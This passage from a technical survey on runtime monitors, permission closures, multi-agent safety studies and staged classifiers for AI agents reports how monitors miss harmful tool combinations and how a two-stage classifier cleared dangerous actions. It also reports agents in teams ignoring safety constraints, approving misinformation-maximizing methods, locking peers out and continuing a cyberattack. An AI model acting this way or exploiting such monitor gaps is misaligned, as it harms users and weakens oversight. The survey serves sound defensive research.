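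| HarnessLens | 5 | 49.5% | – | 123 | 17.4 |
| Hypergraph monitor | 1 | 63.3% | 24.6% | 101 | 19.8 |

Total failures fell from 43 to 1 with the exhaustive check, 3 with the hypergraph monitor, 12 with SHE and 14 with HarnessLens. The monitor checked 20.1 to 33.6 percent of actions and added 19.8 to 32.5 seconds per task, compared with 80.5 to 139.5 seconds for the exhaustive check. The monitor's added time was nearly proportional to the share of actions it checked, so looking up the combinations takes almost no time.

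The difference between one remaining failure and three is too small to show that the exhaustive check is safer. The monitor's lead over the exhaustive check in task success is just as small, at one pair of updates on each of the first two test sets. The table has no task-success figure for an agent without checks, so it doesn't show how much useful work the checks prevented. The comparison also covers only pairs of updates, although failures that need three updates are the main reason to use a hypergraph instead of an ordinary graph.

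The search distance also affects how many failures remain. On AgentDojo, two failures remained when the monitor looked three steps away, and four remained when it looked two steps away. Looking four steps away still left two failures, but the monitor then checked 47.6 percent of actions and added 49.7 seconds per task.

The exhaustive check covered every action on AgentDojo but still missed one failure, so a missing combination can't be the cause. The safety checker most likely classified a harmful action as safe. A better hypergraph wouldn't fix that, because the hypergraph determines only when the checker runs.

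### How runtime checks go wrong

A monitor misses any combination that isn't on its list, and it can also fail because someone described a tool wrongly. In *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts*, Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026) make the second point about a defense that hides dangerous tools so that an agent can't call them. The defense chooses which tools to hide based on their declared effects and risks. Jiang and colleagues measured how the quality of such descriptions affected ChainCaps, which blocked every attack with expert-written descriptions, 90.9 percent with descriptions written from a checklist, and 27.3 percent with naive ones. With the naive descriptions, the agents also completed only half of the harmless tasks.

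Data labels can also disappear when language models paraphrase and combine what they read, as *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) explains. ContrAgent, for instance, recognizes an outsider's text by matching exact values, so it can't follow information that the model has rewritten. Labeling everything the model writes avoids this problem but causes label creep. *Sightline* (2026) instead estimates which inputs influenced each output. In one test it removed half of the unnecessary labels, with a miss rate of 3.9 percent.

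When an agent has memory, the problem can span several sessions. An agent may read a web page on Monday, save a summary, and act on it on Friday. *MemLineage* (2026) points out that Fides, an established system for tracking labels, erases them at the end of each run, so by Friday the monitor would have no record that the summary came from an outsider. *MemLineage* therefore attaches the label to the memory. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) does something similar for agents that condense their experience into short notes, because condensing can lose the record of where the information came from.

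Keeping every label forever can also lead to harmless actions being blocked. When Jiang and colleagues reset the labels between tasks, wrongful blocks on difficult harmless tasks fell from 45 to 20 percent. A reset is safe only if the agent also loses access to the labeled data. For agents that keep their memories, *AgentKernel* (2026) labels each entry separately, so that one secret and one untrusted page don't make most of the memory unusable.

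Finally, the model that judges actions can allow harmful ones or stop harmless ones. The second language model in the customer-service test prevented nearly all forbidden tasks, but it also stopped the agent from completing most of the permitted ones. Even a judge that wrongly stops 2 percent of harmless steps will interrupt about a third of harmless 20-step tasks if its errors are independent.

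## Checking groups of agents that each behave well alone

A monitor that follows one agent can miss harm that results from several agents acting together. Suppose one assistant can read private files and web pages, and another can send messages. Neither has all three permissions, but an instruction planted on a web page could make the first assistant pass a private file to the second, which then sends it to a stranger. Checking each assistant's permissions separately would miss this risk, but computing the closure of their combined permissions, meaning everything they could do together, would reveal it. However, agents often behave differently in a group even though their permissions stay the same, and a permission check would not detect that change.

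One reason agents that behave well alone can fail as a group is that each sees only part of the situation. In a test from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two investments. The facts they shared favored the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent favored the right one. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly. Groups running the Mythos 5 model chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, but groups running other models did so only 17 to 36 percent of the time, below the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

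Agents also react to each other. When Anthropic had agents that couldn't coordinate share a job queue with limited capacity, they flooded it with automatic requests. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. Agents can copy each other's bad behavior, too. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an agent that reasoned it should continue a real cyberattack and cited its peers' actions as justification.

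### When nobody checks the finished program

People are less likely to deal with a problem when they can leave it to someone else in their group, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for it among AI agents. They gave the same programming tasks to a single agent and to a team of one manager and eight coders, all running the same Claude model. The manager divided each task into eight pieces, and the coders couldn't message each other. They ran each task about 30 times with each model in each set-up.

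In the first task, the program had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and catching 95 percent of them meant treating at least 27 patients at $4,000 each. Even with the other 73 discharged at $500 each, the average would be $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost, and the safety score was the share of sepsis cases caught. In the second task, the program recommended 50 news articles from a collection where the most popular ones were mostly misinformation. The safety score was the share of recommendations that weren't misinformation.

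| Model | Team's shortfall on sepsis (points) | Team's shortfall on news (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest shortfall on one task and the smallest on the other, so a good result on one task does not justify trusting a team with another. Using the single agent's trade-off as the standard is debatable, because the teams' programs also saved money. Still, a 59-point shortfall means the team's programs missed more than half of the cases a single agent's programs would have caught.

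To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another AI model read the record of every run and note whether any agent had run the finished program on real data, seen it harm patients, and tried to fix it. On the sepsis task, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, averaged over the five models, but only 4 points higher among runs that were alike in those three behaviors. Diffusion of responsibility therefore accounts statistically for most of the sepsis gap. This doesn't prove cause, because the researchers assigned the set-ups at random but could only observe the behaviors. On the news task, the same adjustment reduced the gap only from 12 points to 10, so most of that gap has some other explanation.

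*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study with the same two tasks, suggests how safety gets lost. Agents tended to ignore any constraint that the manager hadn't written into their part of the work. In one run of the news task, an agent devised a method that maximized misinformation and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced method itself, but approved the proposal without pointing out the conflict.

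### Which remedies helped

Srinivasan and colleagues then changed the teams. In one version, the manager named one coder as safety lead, who was responsible for the whole program and could change any file. In another, the manager wrote a safety specification for all the coders before dividing the work. The table shows how many points each set-up gained over the ordinary team, averaged over the five models.

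| Set-up | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Safety lead only | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety specification only | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |

The lead and the specification worked best together, probably because they work in different ways. With a lead, teams went back to testing the finished program. The specification didn't increase testing but seems to have made the coders more cautious in their own pieces. The lead alone had almost no effect on the news program, so naming a lead isn't a dependable fix.

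Group chat helped some models and not others. Mutual critique was also unreliable, whether it came from other coders, the manager or dedicated agents, even when reviewers were instructed to look for safety problems. On the sepsis task, telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole didn't help either, as one would expect if none of the eight agents acts on a responsibility they all share.

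### One agent for each person

The coders at least had a common goal. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that serve different people who want different things from a shared resource. They compared one agent serving everybody, called the coordinator, with a team in which each person had an agent and the agents could exchange messages. The tests covered 77 scenarios in four settings, usually with 20 runs per scenario:

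- Researchers share a budget of tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, and it is too small for all their jobs.
- Programmers share a queue for merging their changes before a software release.
- Urgent patients need appointments at a fully booked clinic, so somebody else's appointment has to move.
- Friends share a food order or a trip booking, and one of them has a particular request.

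For the first two settings, the table shows the value achieved as a percentage of the best possible. For the clinic, it shows how often the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

| Setting | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merge queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
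| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, the coordinator honored the request about twice as often as the team did.

Many agents in the larger token-budget teams did nothing. As teams grew from four agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent. The inactive agents may have been waiting for others to cut their jobs first, which is reasonable for any one agent. But if most of them wait, the budget goes to the jobs already running.

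Letting agents message each other had mixed effects. On the token budget, the Opus 5 teams' score fell from 30 to 7 percent without messages. At the clinic, where agents could also read shared patient notes, the Opus 5 teams scored 81 percent without messages and 69.5 percent in matched runs with them. In the group orders, the agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but in a third to half of the runs it ordered before reading the message.

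The remedies differed too. Adding a lead raised the token budget score by 13 to 57 points, depending on the team. For the group orders, letting only a lead place the order worked no better than rerunning the failed cases. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73 percent of the failed Opus 5 runs, compared with 45.5 percent for rerunning them without changes.

### Does the pattern of communication matter more than the model?

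The position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (Bajaj, Singh and colleagues, 2026) argues that the safety and fairness of a group of agents depend on its topology, meaning who sees whose output, in what order, and how the group reaches its decision. According to the paper's full title, they do not depend on scale (how large the models are) or alignment (how well their developers have trained them to behave).

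The experiments used 5,760 invented loan applications and varied only the order of four agents: a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate. Each agent read the application and the opinions of those before it, and the last one decided.

| Model | Orders tried | Lowest approval rate | Highest approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 24 | 36.4% | 95.4% |
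| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 24 | 71.5% | 93.2% |
| Qwen, 72 billion parameters | 8 | 71.5% | 93.0% |

Chance can't explain these ranges. With 5,760 independent decisions per order, random variation would produce a range of about 2 points over 24 orders. (The figures come from the paper's appendix, and its main text gives narrower ranges.)

The paper also reports cascades, in which later agents adopt an earlier judgment whether or not it is right. Agents running the large models agreed more than 99.9 percent of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1 percent of errors, compared with about 90 percent and 20 percent for the small model. The later agents were probably following the first, because the order changed the large models' approval rates by more than 20 points. The order would not have mattered if all four agents had judged the applications the same way independently.

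In another arrangement, the four agents gave their opinions independently and a fifth, the judge, decided. This removed the effect of order, but with the small model the judge approved 98 percent of applications, including 95 percent of those with low credit scores. A system that approves nearly everyone can pass a fairness test that compares approval rates between ethnic groups, but it is useless to a lender, a failure Bajaj and colleagues call functional collapse.

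These results show that topology can matter a great deal, but they don't support the second half of the title. The range across orders was 59 points for the small model and about 22 for the larger Llama, and the larger Llama didn't collapse under a judge, so scale clearly matters. The experiments didn't vary alignment. They also measured mainly how much approval rates changed, so a lender can't tell from them which order leads to the best decisions.

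The other studies don't support a general ranking either. In Srinivasan and colleagues' work, the choice of model explained 5 percent of the variation in sepsis scores and the team's set-up another 16 percent, while on the news task the model explained 24 percent and the set-up 6 percent. These set-up figures overstate the role of topology, because a safety lead or a specification changes the agents' instructions more than it changes who talks to whom. With the token budget, replacing the Opus 5 team with a coordinator roughly doubled the score, and so did replacing a Sonnet 5 coordinator with an Opus 5 one.

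More direct tests found little effect from structure. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consulting teams of 3 to 16 agents with different hierarchies and connections. The gap between teams and single agents didn't depend strongly on structure. When Anthropic had groups of agents build a computer game, assigning roles or appointing a chief executive also made little difference, but different models coordinated in very different ways.

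### The case for improving individual agents

Switching to a better model is sometimes enough to remove most of the gap. When Shen and colleagues replaced Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5, the teams' ethics shortfall, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.48 to 0.05 in consulting and from 0.15 to 0.01 on the sepsis task, but stayed at 0.14 on the news task.

Better instructions can also help. At the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to book urgent patients for the same day, to act on information from other callers, and to finish the booking before ending the call. The Opus 5 teams' success rate rose from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, above the coordinator's 84.3 percent, though the coordinator didn't get these instructions.

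Anthropic also gave three agents incompatible orders to rewrite the same program in different languages. In most groups running Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6, the agents either never settled the conflict or ended it by force, such as by one agent locking the others out. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of groups agreed on a truce. The arrangement was the same, so the difference came from the models. Developers may be able to train models directly to cooperate, and Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that they would.

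Improvements measured on single agents don't remove the need to test the group. Opus 4.5 nearly closed the gap on sepsis, but the later Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview showed gaps of 35 to 59 points in a similar test. It also isn't always obvious what counts as an improvement. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* reports that agents tend to average expert and non-expert opinions, which makes their decisions worse but makes it harder for a malicious member to mislead the group.

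### How to test a group

These studies suggest the following procedure:

1. Fix the task, the models, the tools and the limits on time and computing. Keep the instructions comparable too. In the token-budget test, the lead's instructions were to put tokens where they would do the most good, while the coordinator's were to do its best for everyone. Some of the lead's advantage may come from that wording.
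2. Run a single agent with all the information as a baseline, and another with an added reminder about safety. Without the second one, testers can't tell whether a safety lead helps because of its authority or because its instructions mention safety.
3. Vary the team's size, the order in which agents act, and who can communicate with whom. Changing one of these at a time shows its effect most clearly, and a covering array can choose among the combinations when there are too many to run. Include the size planned for actual use. Barry Zhang, Tianyi Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describe a team of 1,000 agents, and tests with nine or 16 may be a poor guide to a team that large.
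4. Score what the group achieves, in its worst runs as well as on average. In one test from *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), a group of nine could finish all its jobs only if at least six agents chose option A and at least two chose B. Giving the members of each group different numbers instead of the same one barely changed the total choosing A, 158 of 216 instead of 160. But it mixed the choices within groups, and nine of the 24 groups finished everything. An average over individual agents would hide this.
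5. Repeat each set-up often enough to separate its effect from chance. The sepsis scores had a standard deviation of about 27 points. With 30 runs of each of two set-ups, the difference between their averages has a margin of error of about 14 points, at 95 percent confidence. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes around 225 runs of each.
6. When testing a remedy on failed runs, rerun some of them unchanged. Nearly half of the failed Opus 5 group orders succeeded the second time with no remedy at all.
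7. Test again whenever the model, the task or the team changes.

These checks take a lot of compute. Paliskara and colleagues report that running 74 of their scenarios once with Opus 5 teams uses about 3.4 billion tokens.

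## Choosing between separate checks and a joint check

A joint check usually takes more computing time than separate checks. The choice between them should also depend on how long people wait for a decision, how many safe options each approach rejects, how many dangers it misses, and how much work it takes to keep its rules up to date.

| Method | Computing time | Delay | Safe options rejected | Dangers missed | Upkeep |
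|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate approvals | very low | short | few if lenient, many if strict | harms that need several decisions | one rule per item |
| Fixed shares of a limit | very low | short | many if demand is uneven | none if the shares fit the limit | new shares when users change |
| Shared ledger | low | short | few, unless charges are cautious | losses that exceed their charges | accurate charges |
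| Closure of permissions | low | short, before approval | combinations that could do harm but rarely would | harms that no rule describes | every rule of combination |
| Monolithic proof | grows very fast with size | long, before release | few | anything outside the model or property | a new proof after each change |
| Split proof | often higher on small systems | long, before release | parts that break an overly strict contract | harms under false assumptions | contracts and assumptions |
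| Tests of t-way combinations | grows fast with t | long, before release | few | larger interactions and rare failures | the list of settings |
| Runtime monitor | low to high | at every checked action | depends on the judge | combinations not on its list | tool descriptions and labels |

Some of these drawbacks are larger than they look. Giving each of ten users an equal fixed share rules out nearly all safe combinations. Splitting a proof often takes longer than checking the whole system. Even the runtime monitor from Zhang and colleagues, which checks only some actions, added 20 to 33 seconds per task.

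Upkeep is easy to overlook because it comes later. Sandboxes, for example, isolate an AI agent from everything it could damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes them as safe, but notes that someone has to configure each new ability and that any task needing the network breaks the isolation.

### When separate checks are enough

Separate checks are exact when the safe set is a product, meaning that every combination of individually safe decisions is safe. For example, an administrator can approve each employee's screen brightness separately, because no mixture of settings harms anyone. If swapping decisions between two safe outcomes ever produces an unsafe one, the set isn't a product, but a few harmless swaps don't prove that it is.

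Separate checks also work when components affect each other only through a narrow interface and something enforces the interface's limits. For example, a program can enforce a file size limit by rejecting oversized files, but stating the limit in a manual isn't enough.

People can approve requests one at a time if a proved budget covers everything the requests share. For each request, the approver then needs to know only its size and the amount left in the budget. This is technically a joint check, since the amount left depends on earlier approvals, but it requires only one subtraction.

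In other cases, some kind of joint check is necessary, but only for decisions that can affect each other.

### Many written rules need only simple checks

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks, or standard tests, for the security and safety of AI agents. It found that 85 percent state no verifiable requirement. Of the 80 benchmarks, 61 percent give no safety instructions, and another 24 percent give only general goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe" without defining the word.

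They then examined the rules for three agents: an airline's customer service agent, a voice assistant for cars, and an assistant for medical records. Ordinary program code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements (74 percent). For 88 of these 93 (95 percent), the code needed only simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. The other five needed a program that tracks the order of events or the flow of information.

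These checks are worth having. Agents running GPT-5 without them broke at least one enforceable rule in 20 to 39 percent of ordinary tasks, even though the rules were in their prompts. The checks prevented those violations and also raised the car assistant's success rate from 59 to 72 percent. The airline agent's gain was small enough to be chance. One likely reason for the improvement is that a blocked agent receives an error message explaining the problem and can try something else.

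The percentages count only written rules, so they don't show that simple checks cover interactions. If nobody has written a rule against a harmful combination, it isn't among the 126 rules. The agents also had narrow jobs and few tools. The airline agent, for example, had no internet access, so it had fewer ways to combine its abilities harmfully than a general office assistant.

All five of the harder rules came from the medical assistant, the only agent whose rules drew on a hazard analysis. An automated version of STPA proposed 5,138 requirements for the assistant, and Hong and colleagues examined only a small sample. Nobody knows how many of the rest concern interactions, and reviewing them all would take a lot of work.

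### How false alarms add up

Each added check adds false alarms. Suppose ten filters each wrongly stop 1 percent of harmless cases, and their errors are independent. A harmless case passes all ten with probability 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4 percent, so together the filters stop 9.6 percent of harmless cases. Keeping the total at 1 percent would require each filter to stop only about 0.1 percent of harmless cases.

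False alarms also add up when one monitor checks many steps. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) considers a monitor that flags 5 percent of an agent's tool calls. If the flags were independent, about 69 percent of the agent's runs would have at least one. Only 59 percent did, because flags tended to occur in the same runs. Developers who want to limit interruptions should therefore set a false-alarm target for the whole task. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines false-alarm risk this way, as the chance of any alarm during a safe sequence.

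The acceptable false-alarm rate depends on what happens after each alarm. In a robot experiment in *RESCUE* (2026), stopping and resetting the robot at every alarm was worthwhile only if the false-alarm rate stayed below 1.01 percent. The actual rate was 7.25 percent, so using the monitor was not worthwhile, although it detected 88 percent of failures. False alarms are less disruptive in the automatic mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When this mode blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason and lets it try another way, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry.

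Frequent requests for approval also make people less careful. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

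Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and people may take more care with their own projects than testers do. Still, a team that relies on one person to approve hundreds of actions separately should expect that person to miss dangerous ones.

### When most alarms are false

If dangerous combinations are rare, most alarms from even an accurate joint check are false. Doctors have the same problem when they screen for rare diseases, as *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) notes.

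Suppose 1 in 1,000 combinations is unsafe. A joint check catches 95 percent of the unsafe ones and wrongly flags 2 percent of the safe ones. Out of 100,000 combinations:

- 100 are unsafe, and the check flags 95 of them.
- 99,900 are safe, and the check flags 1,998 of them.

Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms are right, or about 4.5 percent. In general, let π be the share of combinations that are unsafe, s the share of unsafe ones that the check catches, and q the share of safe ones that it wrongly flags. Bayes' rule, which *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) applies to surveillance, then gives

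share of alarms that are right = πs / (πs + (1 − π)q)

Catching every unsafe combination would raise the share of alarms that are right only from 4.5 to 4.8 percent, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 2 to 0.1 percent would raise it to 49 percent. If a hazard analysis narrowed the search to the riskiest combinations, of which 1 in 20 is unsafe, the share would rise to 71 percent with the original check.

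A check can be worth running even if most of its alarms are false. If each check costs 1 cent and each alarm costs $5 to review, the 100,000 checks cost $11,465, or about $121 for each unsafe combination caught. That is worth paying to prevent a leak of a customer database, but not to prevent someone from being sent to the wrong meeting room. The calculation assumes that reviewers recognize the 95 real dangers among 2,093 alarms, which is doubtful if they have stopped reading carefully.

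In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured how precise a simple joint check can be. They collected 1,520 skills for AI agents from a public registry, and 651 of them passed when checked individually. A program searched the 211,575 possible pairs of these 651 skills for ten dangerous combinations of abilities, such as reading files and sending data out, and flagged 22 percent of the pairs. Someone who installed ten of the 651 skills at random would have 45 pairs, about ten of them flagged.

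A human reviewer examined 200 of the program's matches with help from two language models. The results suggest that about 18 percent of all its matches are real risks, with a 95 percent interval of 11 to 27 percent. Some false alarms occur because the program searches for words and code patterns, so the phrase "no API keys needed" can count as access to passwords. The reviewer didn't examine any unflagged pairs, so the study doesn't show how many risks the program missed. But the program takes less than a millisecond per installation, so it is suitable as a first step before a slower check.

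### A cheap screen before a costly check

In staged checking, a cheap screen examines every case and sends the suspicious ones to a costly joint check. Suppose the screen takes 0.05 seconds, the joint check takes 4 seconds, and the screen sends on a quarter of all cases. The average time is

0.05 + 0.25 × 4 = 1.05 seconds

compared with 4 seconds for running the joint check on everything. The suspicious cases take 4.05 seconds, so staging shortens the average delay but not the longest one.

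Staging also limits how many dangers the system can catch. If the screen sends on 90 percent of unsafe cases and the joint check catches 95 percent of those, the system catches

0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5 percent

of unsafe cases. Even a perfect joint check couldn't raise this above 90 percent, because it never receives the other 10 percent. Designers should therefore let the screen flag generously, since each of its false alarms costs only 4 extra seconds if the joint check clears it. The screen also has to consider combinations. If it examines each part alone, it will clear the cases that are dangerous only in combination, and the joint check will never receive them.

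Claude Code's automatic mode lets low-risk actions, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check. For riskier actions, a language model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls and gives a quick yes or no. If the model flags an action, it rereads the same material and reasons at length. Anthropic tested this on 10,000 tool calls by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

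| Check | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removed most false alarms but also cleared some dangerous actions the first had flagged. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for both stages could range from about 8 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

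### Judging an answer together with its question

A joint check run in stages can use less compute than the separate checks it replaces. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built to keep its models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The earlier system used two classifiers (models trained to recognize forbidden material), one to check the user's question and one to check the answer. An answer can look harmless alone but be harmful as a reply to a particular question, so the new system checks the question and answer together.

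The team went through three versions of the joint check. Computing cost is relative to the earlier system.

| System | Computing cost | Share of real requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of question and answer | 100 | 0.073% |
| Joint check of every exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

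The first joint check cost 50 percent more than the separate checks but refused about half as many requests. The refusal figures include justified refusals, so the share of requests refused by mistake may be lower.

In the last version, the first stage is a probe, a small calculation on numbers that the main model already produces while writing its answer. The probe checks every exchange and takes almost no extra computation. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it sent about 5.5 percent of exchanges to a classifier, and the system then combined the scores from the probe and the classifier to decide whether to refuse. The probe flagged about 110 times as many exchanges as the system refused. Users didn't notice most flags, because a flag only led to a second check. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the whole system adds about 1 percent to the cost of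 running a large model.

Staging accounts for only part of the savings. The version with two classifiers used 5.4 times less compute than the first joint check, but a factor of three came from a more efficient second classifier.

### What to recheck after a change

After a change, a team should first list everything that changed, including anything nobody approved, such as a new version of an outside service. It should then find the earlier results that depended on anything on the list. The table shows what this usually means for the methods above.

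| What changed | Recheck | May be reused |
|---|---|---|
| A component with a contract | whether the new version keeps its guarantee | proofs about the other components |
| An added permission or tool | the closure, continuing from the stored result | everything already in the closure |
| A removed safeguard | every combination that relied on it | results that never relied on it |
| An added requirement | whether it can hold together with the requirements it affects | results for unrelated groups |
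| An agent's memory, prompt or skill | combinations of the new version with related components | records of earlier interactions |
| A new user of a shared limit | fixed shares, or the ledger's charges | the record of amounts already spent |
| The language model | tests, failure rates and false-alarm rates | proofs that hold whatever the model does |

Checking only what a new item adds can save time. When someone installs a skill, the program from Wang and colleagues checks for dangerous combinations that the new skill completes. This works only if the existing set has already passed a full check, because the program doesn't report dangers that were there before.

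The monitor from Zhang and colleagues reuses its record of which components interact, but it checks a combination again for each new action, since the request, its details or the permissions may differ.

Old approvals can also let actions bypass a new check. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that let the agent run almost any command without asking. According to Anthropic, automatic mode sets these broad rules aside and keeps the narrow ones. Otherwise, the most dangerous commands would never reach the classifier.

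A team has to start its checks over when the safety property changes, because the earlier checks tested a different property. It also has to start over when a new connection links parts that earlier checks treated as separate. It should do the same when an incident reveals a missing rule, because every combination that passed without that rule might now fail, and when its records don't show which results depended on the part that changed.
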